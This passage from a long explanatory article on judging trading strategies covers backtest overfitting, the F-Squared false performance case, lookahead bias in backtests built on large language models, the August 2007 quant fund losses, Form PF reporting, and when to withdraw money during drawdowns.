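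Even these periods are optimistic, because they make the expected t-statistic equal to 2, and about half of all such records will fall below that by luck. To have an 80% chance of reaching 2, the strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1 needs about eight years, and the one with a ratio of 0.5 needs about 32. *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, by López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, lists forgetting this as one of five common errors. Few managers leave a model unchanged for even eight years, so an allocator that insists on statistical proof will reject most moderately good strategies along with the bad ones.

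A short record is especially weak evidence when it follows a long search. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) reports a test that covered only 139 trading days, after the researchers had logged 545 trials of various kinds. The luck threshold for one of its strategies was a Sharpe ratio of 0.26 per day, or about 4.1 per year. None of the strategies came close to it.

### What an allocator should ask for

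An allocator that receives a backtest should first ask how many strategies the manager tried. *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (2014) observes that analysts and academics rarely report this number, so investors cannot judge how overfitted a proposal is. CFA Institute (2016), in a digest of research on the problem, notes that anyone correcting a backtest for the number of strategies tried has to assume that number.

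A truthful manager may not know how many independent trials a backtest involved. A researcher might test a hundred versions of a rule that buys stocks trading above their average price, with averages over 50 days, 51 days and so on. These are nearly the same strategy, so they count as far fewer than a hundred independent trials. *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) therefore uses an estimate of the effective number of trials. The researcher's own count can also be too low. Someone who takes an idea from a journal has tested it only once, but many academics may have tried and discarded other ideas on the same data before one of them published this one.

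A dishonest manager can understate how many tests were run. Research staff can run tests on another computer and delete them, and the allocator has no equivalent of the custodian bank that could have exposed Madoff. Gencay's log is complete because every strategy has to pass through one piece of software, but an investor who receives such a log still has to trust that nobody experimented elsewhere first. Quantopian could see more because it owned the testing system, but it could not see what members tried on their own machines.

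An allocator can instead use the formula in reverse, to estimate how many trials of worthless strategies would be enough to produce the manager's backtest. For a four-year backtest with a Sharpe ratio of 1.6, the table gives about 1,000. The allocator can then ask whether the manager's team, with automated search, could have run that many. If it could have done so in an afternoon, the backtest is weak evidence, however many trials the manager reports.

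Results on untouched data are more useful because they do not depend on how many trials the original search included. But if the manager sees a poor result, adjusts the model and tests again, the reserved data become part of the search. An allocator can test the model on data that nobody has seen by having the manager send each day's positions or forecasts to an outside party and waiting for the market results. The outside party needs to record only what arrives and when.

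The allocator should also ask for live results after actual trading costs. A strategy that replaces its whole portfolio 50 times a year, at a cost of 0.1% each time, loses 5% of capital a year to trading. At 10% volatility, this lowers its Sharpe ratio by 0.5. A backtest that assumes unrealistically low costs can leave out that loss.

### F-Squared: signals applied a week early

Correcting for the number of trials does not help if a backtest uses information from the future. Gencay demonstrated this by planting a strategy that used the next day's returns. Its Sharpe ratio was 34.7 on the original data and 51.5 on the later data, and its deflated Sharpe ratio was 1.00, the maximum. Testing on the untouched later data did not expose the leak because the strategy used future returns there too. A Sharpe ratio of 35 is obviously suspicious, but a smaller leak can produce a believable record.

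F-Squared Investments, a Massachusetts firm, sold such a record for five years. Its AlphaSector strategy chose among nine exchange-traded funds, each covering one US industry, and held those whose prices were trending upward. The firm advertised that investors' money had followed the strategy since April 2001 and that its results were "not backtested". According to the SEC's order *In the Matter of F-Squared Investments, Inc* (2014), its chief executive, Howard Present, did not put the strategy together until 2008.

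Present obtained buy and sell signals from a private wealth adviser's college intern. For the years up to mid-2008, these signals depended on whether a fund's average price over the past 61 or 41 weeks had risen since the week before. F-Squared then tried several rules for turning the signals into a portfolio, so the record also involved some selection. But most of its apparent success arose because the analyst who calculated it mistakenly applied each signal one week too early. If a fund fell sharply during a week and pulled its average down, the simulated strategy sold before the fall that had caused the signal.

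The SEC calculated what $100,000 invested in April 2001 would have become by August 2008:

| Investment | Final value | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 index | $128,000 | $28,000 |
| AlphaSector backtest with correct dates | $138,000 | $38,000 |
| AlphaSector as advertised | $235,000 | $135,000 |

The analyst noticed the problem in late September 2008 and told Present, but F-Squared kept advertising the inflated record until September 2013. By mid-2014, about $28.5 billion followed AlphaSector's signals.

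Virtus Investment Advisers, which hired F-Squared to run mutual funds, had plenty of chances to discover that F-Squared's "live" record was back-tested. According to the SEC's order *In the Matter of Virtus Investment Advisers, Inc* (2015), Virtus doubted the record from the start but took no steps to establish whether anyone had traded on the signals before 2008. In autumn 2009 the brokerage industry's self-regulator, FINRA, told Virtus that the record was back-tested and that such results could be manipulated. In May 2013 the firm that supplied the signals told Virtus that it had tried and failed to recreate the record, and Virtus did not follow this up either. Its AlphaSector funds grew from $191 million at the end of 2009 to about $11.5 billion by 2013.

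Virtus could have checked the track record without understanding the algorithm, by asking for account statements from one client who had supposedly followed the strategy in, say, 2004. No such statements existed, because the adviser who had supposedly used the strategy traded case by case and had never run anything like it. Present himself asked the adviser for an audited record in January 2009 and did not get one. In 2012 the signal supplier's executives told him that the former intern had been 14 years old in 2001.

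Finding the date error required a different check, which was to recalculate the results from dated signals and prices, as the supplier did in 2013. The person checking needs to know the signals and the portfolio rules, but not how the algorithm produces the signals. A simpler version is to delay every trade in a backtest by one period. A strategy based on weekly trends should not lose nearly all of its advantage when it trades a week later, but AlphaSector's advantage would have vanished.

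F-Squared admitted wrongdoing and paid $35 million (SEC, 2014), then filed for bankruptcy the following July (InvestmentNews, *F-Squared haunts Virtus as fund distributor pays $16.5M*, 2015). Virtus paid $16.5 million without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC fined 13 more advisers a total of $2.2 million for repeating F-Squared's claims without obtaining enough documentation (*Investment Advisers Paying Penalties for Advertising False Performance Claims*, 2016). In 2017, a jury found that Howard Present had broken the law intentionally or recklessly. A court ordered him to pay about $13.8 million, and the SEC barred him from the industry (*In the Matter of Howard B. Present*, 2018).

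### Language models that remember the test period

A backtest of a trading system built on a large language model can use information from the future even when the input data are correctly dated. Suppose a manager uses a model trained on text up to the end of 2025 and runs a backtest for February 2020. The software may give the model only news from before that date, but the model's training text covers the pandemic and the market crash that followed. If the model recommends selling airline stocks, the manager cannot tell whether the recommendation came from the news or from training data that included the outcome.

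*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) reports that when Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu asked a language model to recall past values of economic and financial variables, it often reproduced them almost word for word. Instructing the model to ignore anything after a certain date did not stop this, and neither did masking identifying details.

*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* proposes a statistical test that needs no access to the model's internals. The tester asks the model whether a given price went up or down and estimates how likely the model is to recall the answer. A regression then shows whether the model's forecasts are more accurate for events it is more likely to recall. If the forecasts were right 60% of the time for those events and 50% of the time for the rest, recall would be the likely source of the apparent skill.

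*Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (2026) points out that a model can pass such a test and still have the memory, since another question might draw it out. *Agentic Trading* (2026) describes "blindfolded" tests, in which some researchers hide company names and dates from the model. But a month in which oil prices briefly turned negative is easy to recognize without a date. Hiding the details may also remove information that a genuine forecaster would use.

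Researchers can train a model only on text from before the test period, if the text is reliably dated. Most managers instead rent a model from a technology company and rely on its stated training cutoff, which *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* treats as a vendor's statement rather than independent verification. The same problem affects Gencay's search. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025, so its training data probably covered much of the 2022–2025 period that the search used as untouched data. The search's best strategy failed anyway, which makes the negative result more convincing. If the strategy had succeeded, the test could not have ruled out memorization.

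Data from after the model's training are the safest choice, though a poor result on them does not prove that the earlier success came from memorized data, because the market may have changed. Such data are also scarce. If training ended six months ago, there are only six months of clean data, over which a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 would have an expected t-statistic of about 0.7. If the manager then switches to a newer model, its training data may include those six months, and the clean record has to start again.

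## The August 2007 losses at quantitative equity funds

Even a long and honest live record may not reveal crowding, which occurs when several funds buy and short the same stocks. One fund's hurried selling then moves prices against all the others, however good their forecasts are. The risk may not show in a fund's returns until somebody has to sell. In August 2007 somebody apparently had to sell, and quantitative stock funds lost 5% to 30%, as mentioned earlier.

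### Five days in August

The trouble started in the US subprime mortgage market, where quantitative equity funds had little or no money. Homeowners with poor credit were defaulting, and investors in their loans were losing heavily. In June two Bear Stearns credit funds collapsed. In July the hedge fund Sowood lost more than half its value, and its portfolio went to a rival, Citadel. Market-neutral stock funds mostly held exchange-traded shares, and even a fall in the stock market should have had little effect on them.

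On Monday 6 August, the S&P 500 rose 2.4%. It rose again on Tuesday and Wednesday, and nothing unusual happened in bonds, currencies or commodities. Yet model-driven stock funds lost heavily on those two days, while other kinds of hedge fund reported no major losses. On Thursday the S&P fell almost 3% as the French bank BNP Paribas suspended withdrawals from three mortgage-related funds, and most market-neutral funds lost money again. Their losses had now passed every statistical threshold they used for extreme returns, and many had been selling positions as their losses grew. On Friday the S&P barely moved, but the prices of the stocks that had caused the losses moved back, reversing much of the week's damage, though funds that had sold missed part of the recovery.

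Khandani and Lo collected losses reported in the Wall Street Journal. Renaissance had told investors that a key fund was down 8.7% for the month. Highbridge's Statistical Opportunities fund had lost 18% by Wednesday, and the largest fund at Tykhe Capital, a firm with about $1.8 billion, had lost about 20%. Goldman Sachs's Global Equity Opportunities fund lost more than 30% in a week. Trading Economics' *Goldman Sachs fights back by putting $3 billion on its hedge fund* (2007) puts the Goldman fund's loss at 28%, or $1.4 billion, over two weeks.

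### What a 25-standard-deviation loss means

David Viniar, Goldman's chief financial officer, said that the firm had seen "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". If daily returns followed a bell curve, a loss that large would occur about once in 10^135 years, and even a loss of 7 standard deviations would occur only once in three billion years.

Several 25-standard-deviation losses in a row are overwhelming evidence that the estimated standard deviation was wrong. Suppose a risk model estimates a fund's daily volatility at 0.4%, and the fund loses 10% in a day. That loss is 25 standard deviations by the model's estimate. If the true volatility that week was 4%, the loss is only 2.5 standard deviations, which is bad but not extraordinary.

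Khandani and Lo call it "disingenuous" to claim that a strategy works except in 25-standard-deviation events. They write that either extreme returns are far more common than the bell curve implies or volatility occasionally jumps. A model that estimates volatility from past returns will miss both possibilities if those returns include no example of either. Few of these funds had experienced a rushed sale by a large competitor with the same positions. Khandani and Lo quote Rothman, an investment-bank analyst, who wrote that the risk models had not allowed for "quant managers/models becoming our own asset class, creating our own contagion".

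The funds' own trading also lowered measured volatility. Many of them bought stocks that had just fallen and shorted stocks that had just risen, which dampens price swings. Managers used the low volatility figure to justify more leverage.

A risk committee can test for this problem using only the fund's daily returns and the risk model's volatility forecast for each day. If returns follow a bell curve, a loss of more than 3 standard deviations should happen about once in three years. If a fund has had five such losses in a year, its volatility forecast is too low, however the model works.

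### A stand-in for the funds

Khandani and Lo had no data from any of the funds involved, so they simulated a simple strategy that academics had published in 1990. Each day it buys the stocks that did worse than average the day before and shorts those that did better, on the theory that part of each move will reverse. With N stocks, the formula is

position in a stock = −(1/N) × (its return yesterday − the average return of all N stocks yesterday).

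Suppose four stocks returned +4%, +1%, −1% and −4% yesterday, an average of zero. With $100 to invest on each side, the strategy shorts $80 of the first stock and $20 of the second, and buys $20 of the third and $80 of the fourth. If the first stock now falls 1%, the fourth rises 1% and the other two don't move, the strategy earns $1.60. If the first instead rises another 1% and the fourth falls another 1%, it loses $1.60.

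The return on the fund's capital also depends on leverage:

return = (L ÷ 2) × (profit ÷ I).

I is the dollar amount of stock bought, which equals the amount sold short, and L is the leverage. A fund with $100 of capital that buys $100 of stock and shorts $100 has a leverage of 2, and Khandani and Lo call its returns "unleveraged". At 8:1 leverage, every return is four times the unleveraged return.

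Khandani and Lo simulated the strategy on nearly all US common stocks from January 1995 to August 2007, to compare August 2007 with normal times. In 1995 it earned an average of 1.38% a day, or 345% a year. Nobody could have earned that in practice, since the simulation ignores trading costs and the strategy required daily trades in almost 4,800 stocks. By 2007 the average had dropped to 0.13% a day, as more investors traded on the same reversals and markets became calmer and cheaper to trade.

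A manager whose investors expected the old returns could make up the difference by borrowing. To match the strategy's 1998 return at 2:1 leverage, a manager would have needed the following:

| Year | Average daily return at 2:1 | Leverage needed to match 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 0.57% | 2.0 |
| 2000 | 0.44% | 2.6 |
| 2004 | 0.37% | 3.0 |
| 2005 | 0.26% | 4.4 |
| 2006 | 0.15% | 7.8 |
| 2007 | 0.13% | 9.0 |

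These figures are calculations, not records of what funds borrowed, though Khandani and Lo say that leverage between 4:1 and 10:1 was common at such funds and used 8:1 in their simulation of the crisis. The last column below starts with $100 of capital on Monday night.

| Day | S&P 500 | Stand-in at 2:1 | Stand-in at 8:1 | Capital at the close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 August | +2.42% | +0.50% | +2.01% | $100 |
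| Tuesday 7 August | +0.62% | −1.16% | −4.64% | $95 |
| Wednesday 8 August | +1.44% | −2.83% | −11.33% | $85 |
| Thursday 9 August | −2.95% | −2.86% | −11.43% | $75 |
| Friday 10 August | +0.04% | +5.92% | +23.67% | $93 |

So a strategy published in a journal lost money on the same days as the funds with secret models, and at a plausible leverage it lost about as much. Its daily volatility in 2006 was 0.52%, or 0.90% over three days, because volatility grows with the square root of time. The unleveraged loss of 6.85% from Tuesday to Thursday was therefore 7.6 standard deviations, and Friday's gain was 11.4 standard deviations. Yet the unleveraged returns for the five days add up to −0.43%, which is ordinary for a week, so an overseer who received only weekly figures for such a strategy at low leverage would have seen nothing unusual.

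### The unwind hypothesis

Khandani and Lo attribute the losses to somebody closing a very large market-neutral portfolio in a hurry. To close such a portfolio, a fund sells the stocks it owns and buys back the ones it has shorted. The stocks it sells fall in price and the ones it buys back rise, so any other fund with similar positions loses on both sides. Some of those funds then cut their own positions, which pushes prices further in the same direction. When the selling stops, buyers notice the mispricing, and the price moves reverse.

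The seller may have been a bank's trading desk or a multi-strategy fund that needed cash to cover losses on mortgage securities, even if it was satisfied with its stock model. Those securities had few buyers, but it could sell large-company shares within minutes. The timing fits this explanation because firms take several business days to value their portfolios after the end of a month, so some may have first learned the full extent of July's credit losses around 7 August.

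The way losses varied with company size also supports the hypothesis. When Khandani and Lo sorted stocks into ten groups by size, the stand-in strategy lost about 9% in three days in some of the middle groups. It lost less than 4% among the largest companies and made money among the smallest. Big quantitative funds would have preferred the middle groups, since the largest stocks offered them little profit and the smallest were too hard to trade in volume.

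For comparison, they ran the same strategy through August and September 1998, when the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed after heavy losses on bonds. They report no sign of stress. This is slightly overstated, since the strategy lost 1.62% on 31 August 1998 and gained 6.59% the next day, but it had no run of losses like the one in 2007. They suggest the two periods differed because by 2007 more firms ran credit and stock strategies side by side, and the stock strategies had grown larger and used more borrowed money.

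If the hypothesis is right, the losses are almost no evidence of whether the funds' signals worked. Khandani and Lo illustrate this with a deliberately arbitrary strategy that buys every stock whose official identification number is odd and shorts every stock whose number is even. If several large funds did this and one of them liquidated, the others would lose money whether or not the strategy had any merit. An allocator that fired its manager on the evidence of that week alone would have been judging the model by losses that another fund's need for cash had caused.

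### What the transaction data added

In their 2008 follow-up, Khandani and Lo used records of about 805 million trades in S&P 1500 stocks between July and September 2007. They ranked the stocks by five well-known measures that quantitative funds might use. Three compare a company's share price with its book value, earnings or cash flow, and two track momentum in its share price or earnings. A fund following such a measure buys the stocks at one end of the ranking and shorts those at the other. If funds were closing these positions, trading should have been unusually heavy at both ends.

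In early August, a stock's distance from the middle of the five rankings explained more than 10% of the differences in trading activity between stocks. The five-day average of that figure was below 5% from January through June 2007, but it stayed above 5% through the autumn. Khandani and Lo therefore concluded that the selling began in July and continued long after the press had lost interest.

To date the selling more precisely, Khandani and Lo ran a faster version of the stand-in strategy, which buys the stocks that fell most over the last five minutes and shorts those that rose most. Like a market-maker, it buys from traders who want to sell and earns a little when the price recovers. It loses money when a large seller keeps pushing prices in one direction. By applying it to different groups of stocks, they identified a brief unwind on 1 August, from 10:45 to 11:30 a.m., and a larger one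 on 6 August, from the opening of the market until about 1 p.m. The funds' heavy losses began on 7 August.

On Wednesday 8 August, the five-minute strategy lost an average of 0.19% per trade, compared with about 0.01% on Monday and Tuesday and a normal small profit before that. Khandani and Lo infer that many market-makers had pulled out. Official dealers on the exchanges have a duty to keep trading, but by 2007 fast-trading hedge funds did much of the market-making and could stop at any time. Those who stayed earned a great deal, as the original daily strategy gained 8.2% before leverage on positions based on Wednesday's returns and held for five days.

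The claim that market-makers withdrew is the least certain part of this account. Losses on a market-making strategy show that sellers outweighed buyers, which could mean fewer buyers or more selling. Khandani and Lo favor the first explanation partly because trading in stocks at the top and bottom of most rankings was no heavier on Wednesday than earlier in the week. They also cite a jump in how far each trade moved prices, but it came on Friday, two days after the supposed withdrawal.

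Khandani and Lo stress in both papers that their evidence is indirect. They saw no fund's positions or prime broker's records, and they could not tell whether the first seller was meeting a lender's demand or had chosen to reduce its borrowing as a precaution. In 2007 they wrote that some people in the industry knew what had happened. A year later they took this back, because even the funds involved might not have understood what was happening around them. A manager who told investors on 8 August that the losses were a mystery may have been sincere. To outsiders, such losses can also look like the result of an internal fault, such as the coding error that AXA Rosenberg introduced the same year.

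### Selling, holding and adding capital

The simulated fund began Tuesday with $100 of capital and $800 of positions, a leverage ratio of 8:1. By Thursday night its capital had fallen to $75, so it had to cut its positions to about $600 to keep that ratio. If it had kept all $800, its leverage would have risen to about 11:1. Even a fund that kept the same leverage target therefore had to sell that week.

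If the fund stayed at 8:1 through Friday, it ended the week with $93. Cutting its positions further gave these results, before trading costs:

| Action | After Tuesday's close | After Wednesday's close | After Thursday's close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the positions | $95 | $89 | $84 |
| Sell everything | $95 | $85 | $75 |

Only the funds that cut leverage after a single bad day did better than those that held on. But nobody knew on Thursday night that Friday would bring a rebound. If Friday had repeated Thursday's losses, the fund that stayed at 8:1 would have fallen to $66. The sell-offs of 2025 and 2026 again raised the separate question of whether a fund should commit in advance to cutting at a set loss.

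Khandani and Lo report that investors who cut their risk during August 2007 lost the most, while many long-term investors made money that month. One index of equity market-neutral funds lost only 0.39% for the month. An allocator whose manager held its positions might have learned about the episode from the news rather than from the fund's monthly return. That allocator would have had good reason to ask for the fund's daily returns and its lowest point of the month, because a fund can come close to failing mid-month and still report an ordinary monthly return.

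On 13 August, Goldman Sachs (2007) announced a $3 billion investment in its Global Equity Opportunities fund and blamed "overlapping trades" and rising volatility and correlations for the trouble at quantitative funds. It said market prices had fallen below the level that fundamentals supported. InvestmentNews' *Troubled Goldman fund on upswing* (2007) reports that $2 billion of the money came from Goldman and the rest from outside investors, including the billionaire Eli Broad.

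New capital lowers a fund's leverage without any selling. Goldman's fund had $3.6 billion left, and if its positions had been six times that, the extra $3 billion would have brought its leverage down to about 3.3:1. The fund gained 12% the following week. Goldman waived the 2% management fee for new investors and halved its share of their profits, according to InvestmentNews' *Goldman cuts hedge fund fees* (2007). An investor who had been in the fund before the losses was still down by about a fifth after the rebound.

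That week, Goldman's fund gained 12% while the simulated strategy lost about 1.5% at 2:1 leverage. The two had fallen together, but their returns then diverged, probably because the fund relied on slower signals than the previous day's price moves. An allocator can use a stand-in to detect that a type of strategy is under pressure, but not to predict what a particular fund will do next.

Goldman instead cut risk and leverage at two of its other funds, North American Equity Opportunities and Global Alpha, its largest hedge fund (Goldman Sachs gave both steps in the same statement). Global Alpha's troubles began well before August. It had lost almost 40% since July 2006, while the S&P 500 returned 16%, according to The Financial Express' *Global Alpha falls 26pc in '07* (2007). A bad week in a crowded market explains only part of that record, and investors had reason to ask what caused the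 rest of the losses.

### What an allocator could have known

Several of the conditions that made the week so costly were visible in advance, even to investors who did not know a fund's model. In a study soon afterward, Goldman's asset managers wrote that it was not clear there had been "any obvious early warning signs", and that nobody could have forecast the extent of the selling. They were right that its date and size were unpredictable.

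At the end of 2006, any allocator with a programmer and a database of share prices could have run the stand-in strategy and found that its average return had fallen by about three-quarters since 1998. If a similar fund had reported steady returns over the same years, its manager had either found better signals or borrowed more. The allocator could have asked for the fund's leverage at the end of each year. Those few figures would not have revealed any trade secrets.

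Crowding was harder to measure. In one hedge-fund database, funds in the two main stock categories managed over $160 billion at the start of 2007, and the average fund had grown to $229 million from $62 million in 1994. About $75 billion more was in 130/30 accounts, which short stocks for many of the same reasons. Many managers also used the same commercial risk software and studied the same historical data. These facts made overlap likely but did not prove that any two funds owned the same stocks.

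An allocator with separately managed accounts could have checked for overlap by comparing its managers' positions. Others had to rely on Form 13F, a public filing in which large managers list the US stocks they own. The filing omits short positions and can appear up to 45 days after a quarter ends, so investors can learn little from it about a fund that replaces its portfolio every few days.

The benefit of spreading money over several funds depended on how closely their returns moved together. Suppose an allocator holds equal amounts of ten market-neutral funds, each with a volatility of 8%. If the correlation between them is 0.1, the group's volatility is about 3.5%. If the correlation rises to 0.8 because the funds are all selling the same stocks, the group's volatility is about 7.2%, only slightly less than that of a single fund.

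A quantitative equity fund's clean record before August 2007 was weak evidence that it could not suffer such losses. Khandani and Lo compare these funds' strategies to a gamble with a 98% chance of earning $100,000 and a 2% chance of losing $1 million, which earns $78,000 on average. A fund that takes this gamble once a year has an 82% chance of going ten years without a loss, so most allocators who check a ten-year record will find nothing wrong. Insurers that cover hurricanes face similar odds and hold enough capital to survive a bad year.

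The terms of a fund's loans matter as much as their size. Suppose a prime broker requires capital equal to 10% of a fund's positions. On Thursday night the fund in the simulation holds $600 of positions and has $75 of capital, enough to support $750. If the broker raises the requirement to 15%, the capital supports only $500, and the fund must sell $100 of stock at the worst prices of the week. An allocator can ask how much notice the broker must give before raising its requirement, and how much spare cash the fund keeps. Khandani and Lo add that lenders can revalue exchange-traded stocks continuously, so a fund that owns them may hit its borrowing limit sooner than one whose assets are priced monthly.

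They doubt that managers and brokers would have reduced leverage voluntarily, even if everyone had seen the danger. Once the others cut back, each firm could earn more by borrowing again. An allocator can write a leverage limit into the contract for its own account, but the limit does not protect it from forced selling by funds that have no such limit.

### Form PF and prime-broker data

In 2007 no US agency could see how much risk these funds shared. Khandani and Lo noted that regulators could not get the necessary data from hedge funds or their lenders. Congress addressed this in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which led to Form PF. The form goes to the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives. A council of regulators also uses it to monitor threats to the financial system. Advisers with at least $150 million in private funds must file the form, and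 those with at least $1.5 billion in hedge funds must report more often and in more detail.

A quarterly form would not have captured a sell-off that lasted four days, but it might have shown regulators earlier that many stock funds were raising their leverage at the same time.

In February 2024 the CFTC and SEC adopted amendments to Form PF that would require more detail, but advisers have never had to comply with them. On 31 August 2026 the agencies postponed the deadline for the fourth time, to 1 July 2027, according to their *Form PF; Reporting Requirements for All Filers and Large Hedge Fund Advisers* (2026). They acknowledged that they would not have the new information if a major market event happened before then. Morrison Foerster's *Form PF Amendments Compliance Date Extension* (2026) confirms that advisers may keep using the old form in the meantime. When the agencies announced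 the third delay in 2025, SEC Commissioner Caroline Crenshaw objected that its purpose was "to buy ourselves more time to write them out of existence", as quoted in FindKnowDo's *CFTC and SEC Extend Form PF Compliance Deadline*.

The SEC and CFTC have since proposed to collect less information. The SEC's *Proposed Amendments to Form PF* (2026) summarizes the April 2026 proposal, which would raise the basic filing threshold from $150 million to $1 billion and the threshold for large hedge-fund advisers from $1.5 billion to $10 billion. Almost half of current filers would no longer have to file, according to Newsfile's *SEC and CFTC Jointly Propose Amendments to Reduce Private Fund Reporting Burdens*. The agencies had not made a final decision by mid-September.

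The higher basic threshold would exempt only the smallest advisers, who manage very little of the money. Mayer Brown (2026) cites official estimates that the form would still cover 94% of private-fund assets, down from 96%. The higher threshold for large hedge-fund advisers matters more for crowding. Advisers with between $1.5 billion and $10 billion in hedge funds would stop filing the detailed sections and report once a year, according to Honigman's *SEC and CFTC Propose Form PF "Burden-Reduction" Amendments*. Tykhe, which managed $1.8 billion and lost 20%, would have fallen into that group if all its money was in hedge funds. The proposal would also simplify what large advisers report about their exposure to lenders and trading partners, information regulators would want if one fund's losses were spreading to others.

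Prime brokers have better data. Several large ones now combine their clients' positions, remove the names, and send clients regular reports on average leverage and on the stocks that hedge funds most often own or short. An allocator can ask its managers whether they receive these reports and how much of their portfolio overlaps with the most crowded stocks. But each report covers only the positions held at that broker. It also reaches many funds around the same time, so a warning that a stock is crowded could prompt several of them to sell.

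## When to withdraw money from a losing model: Renaissance and the multi-manager funds

When a fund loses money, an allocator has to decide whether its model was unlucky or has stopped working. *Drawdowns* (Van Hemert, Ganz and colleagues, 2020) lists several reasons a signal can stop working, including changes in the market, competition, staff turnover and a fund that has taken in too much money. An outsider can rarely tell whether any of these has happened, and the people who run an unexplained signal may not know either. Staying with a signal that has stopped working and leaving one that still works are both expensive mistakes.

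### How far one loss should change an allocator's mind

Suppose an allocator thinks a model is 80% likely to work. A working model has an expected return of 10% a year, and one that doesn't work has an expected return of zero. Both have an annual volatility of 10%. The model then loses 10% in a year.

That result is two standard deviations below the average for a working model and one standard deviation below the average for a dead model. The bell curve's relative heights at those points are e^−2 = 0.135 and e^−0.5 = 0.607, so the loss is about 4.5 times as likely if the model is dead. The allocator began with odds of 4 to 1 that the model worked. Dividing those odds by 4.5 gives 0.89 to 1, or a 47% probability that the model works.

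The general rule is

new odds = old odds × exp(S × z − S² × T ÷ 2).

S is the working model's expected return divided by its volatility, z is the total return in units of annual volatility, and T is the time in years. In the example S is 1, z is −1 and T is 1. The answer moves a good deal when the assumptions change:

| Change to the example | Probability that the model works |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
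| Allocator was 95% confident at the start | 81% |
| Allocator was 50% confident at the start | 18% |
| Volatility is 20% in both cases | 73% |
| The 10% loss takes one month | 59% |
| The model gains 10% the following year | 60% |

The starting confidence matters most, but it is also the least reliable number because it often comes from a backtest. A sudden loss is weaker evidence that the signal has stopped working than a slow loss of the same size, because working and failed models have similar expected returns over a single month. A 10% loss in a month is better evidence that the volatility estimate is wrong. The last row shows that an ordinary good year does not restore the confidence lost in the bad year, which is discouraging for a manager.

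Even if the probability is correct, the decision also depends on the alternatives. At 47%, the model's expected return is 4.7%, slightly more than the 4% available on cash but little compensation for the risk. If the allocator can find another model that is 80% likely to work, the replacement's expected return is 8%, and moving makes sense unless it costs more than the extra return is worth.

Access to a model's code would not make it easy to decide when to withdraw money. In August 2007 Renaissance's Medallion fund lost about a fifth of its value in days, and its executives were about to start selling when the market rebounded, according to The Reformed Broker's *The Billion-Dollar Lesson* (2016). Medallion ended the year up 85.9%.

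### How deep a normal drawdown can be

Allocators seldom do this calculation. More often they watch the drawdown and leave when it feels too large. Rej, Seager and Bouchaud (2017), in *You are in a drawdown. When should you start worrying?*, worked out how large that is for a strategy with a known Sharpe ratio and bell-curve returns. After ten years of trading, the strategy has a 5% chance of being in a drawdown deeper than

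1.5 × annual volatility ÷ Sharpe ratio,

and a 5% chance of being in one that has lasted longer than 2.14 ÷ (Sharpe ratio)² years. For a fund with 10% volatility, the limits are:

| Sharpe ratio | Depth | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30% | about 7 years |
| 1.0 | 15% | 2.1 years |
| 2.0 | 7.5% | 6 months |

The formula gives 8.6 years for the top row, but a ten-year record leaves little room for a drawdown that long. When a drawdown passes the limit, the strategy may have had bad luck, its true Sharpe ratio may be lower than the manager believed, or its returns may not follow a bell curve. Rej and colleagues acknowledge that the test cannot distinguish bad luck from a Sharpe ratio that was overestimated. They work for Capital Fund Management, which benefits when clients are patient, but anyone can check the mathematics.

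Whether a loss looks ordinary can depend on how it is measured. Landolfi (2026), in *Drawdown Risk Beyond Brownian Motion*, simulated thousands of track records. For a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1 and 10% volatility, the worst drawdown in the first year is typically 7.7%, and exceeds 13.2% one time in ten. The deepest loss below the starting value is typically 2.7%, and exceeds 9.3% one time in ten. The model in the earlier example finished 10% below its starting value. If it fell more or less steadily, its drawdown looks ordinary, but its loss from the start looks alarming because it exceeds the one-in-ten level. An allocator should choose the measure before a loss occurs, because afterward it will be tempted to choose the one that supports what it already wants to do.

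These limits also assume that the allocator knows the true Sharpe ratio. Landolfi calculates that a measured ratio of 1 over three years has a standard error of about 0.71, so the true ratio could easily be from 0.3 to 1.7. At 10% volatility, a fund with a true ratio of 1.5 has a one-in-ten chance of a drawdown of about 15% or more over three years. For a fund with a ratio of 0.5, the drawdown with the same probability is about 25%.

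A fixed drawdown limit that seems prudent can exclude nearly every manager. LeCompte's *Maximum Drawdown as Portfolio/Strategy Performance Metric* summarizes simulations by Van Hemert and colleagues, in which a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 and 10% volatility has a 97% chance of a 10% drawdown within ten years and a 43% chance of a 20% drawdown. The chance of a 20% drawdown rises to 55% when the simulations use historical US stock returns instead of a normal distribution. Van Hemert and colleagues still find drawdown rules useful for catching managers who have lost their edge, but they favor a limit that loosens over time because even a good manager will eventually have a bad stretch.

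An investor who tolerates a loss of a given size must also allow enough time to recover from it. For a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1 and 10% volatility, the cutoff for the worst 5% of outcomes at each date reaches its lowest point, a loss of 6.8%, after about eight months and returns to zero only after 2.7 years. The recovery takes three times as long as the fall, which Bailey and López de Prado call the "triple penance rule" in *Stop-outs under serial correlation and the triple penance rule*. A firm that tolerates a 6.8% loss but dismisses any manager still showing a loss after a year is therefore applying inconsistent standards. Bailey and López de Prado also estimate that firms relying on the Sharpe ratio dismiss up to three times as many skilled managers as they intend, because these firms wrongly assume that returns are independent and normally distributed.

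### Renaissance's clients in 2020

In 2020 Renaissance's clients had to judge the firm from outside, as its own staff had tried to judge Madoff's secret strategy in 2003. All three of the firm's funds for outsiders lost heavily that year, according to Bloomberg's *Renaissance Clients Pull Out After Firm's Rotten Run of Results*. The largest, Renaissance Institutional Equities Fund (RIEF), lost 19%. Institutional Diversified Alpha (RIDA) lost 32%, and Institutional Diversified Global Equities lost 31%. The S&P 500 gained about 18%, and Medallion, which Renaissance reserves for current and former partners, gained 76%.

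Renaissance told clients in September that it had hedged too little during the March crash and then too much from April to June, because its trading models "overcompensated" for the original trouble.

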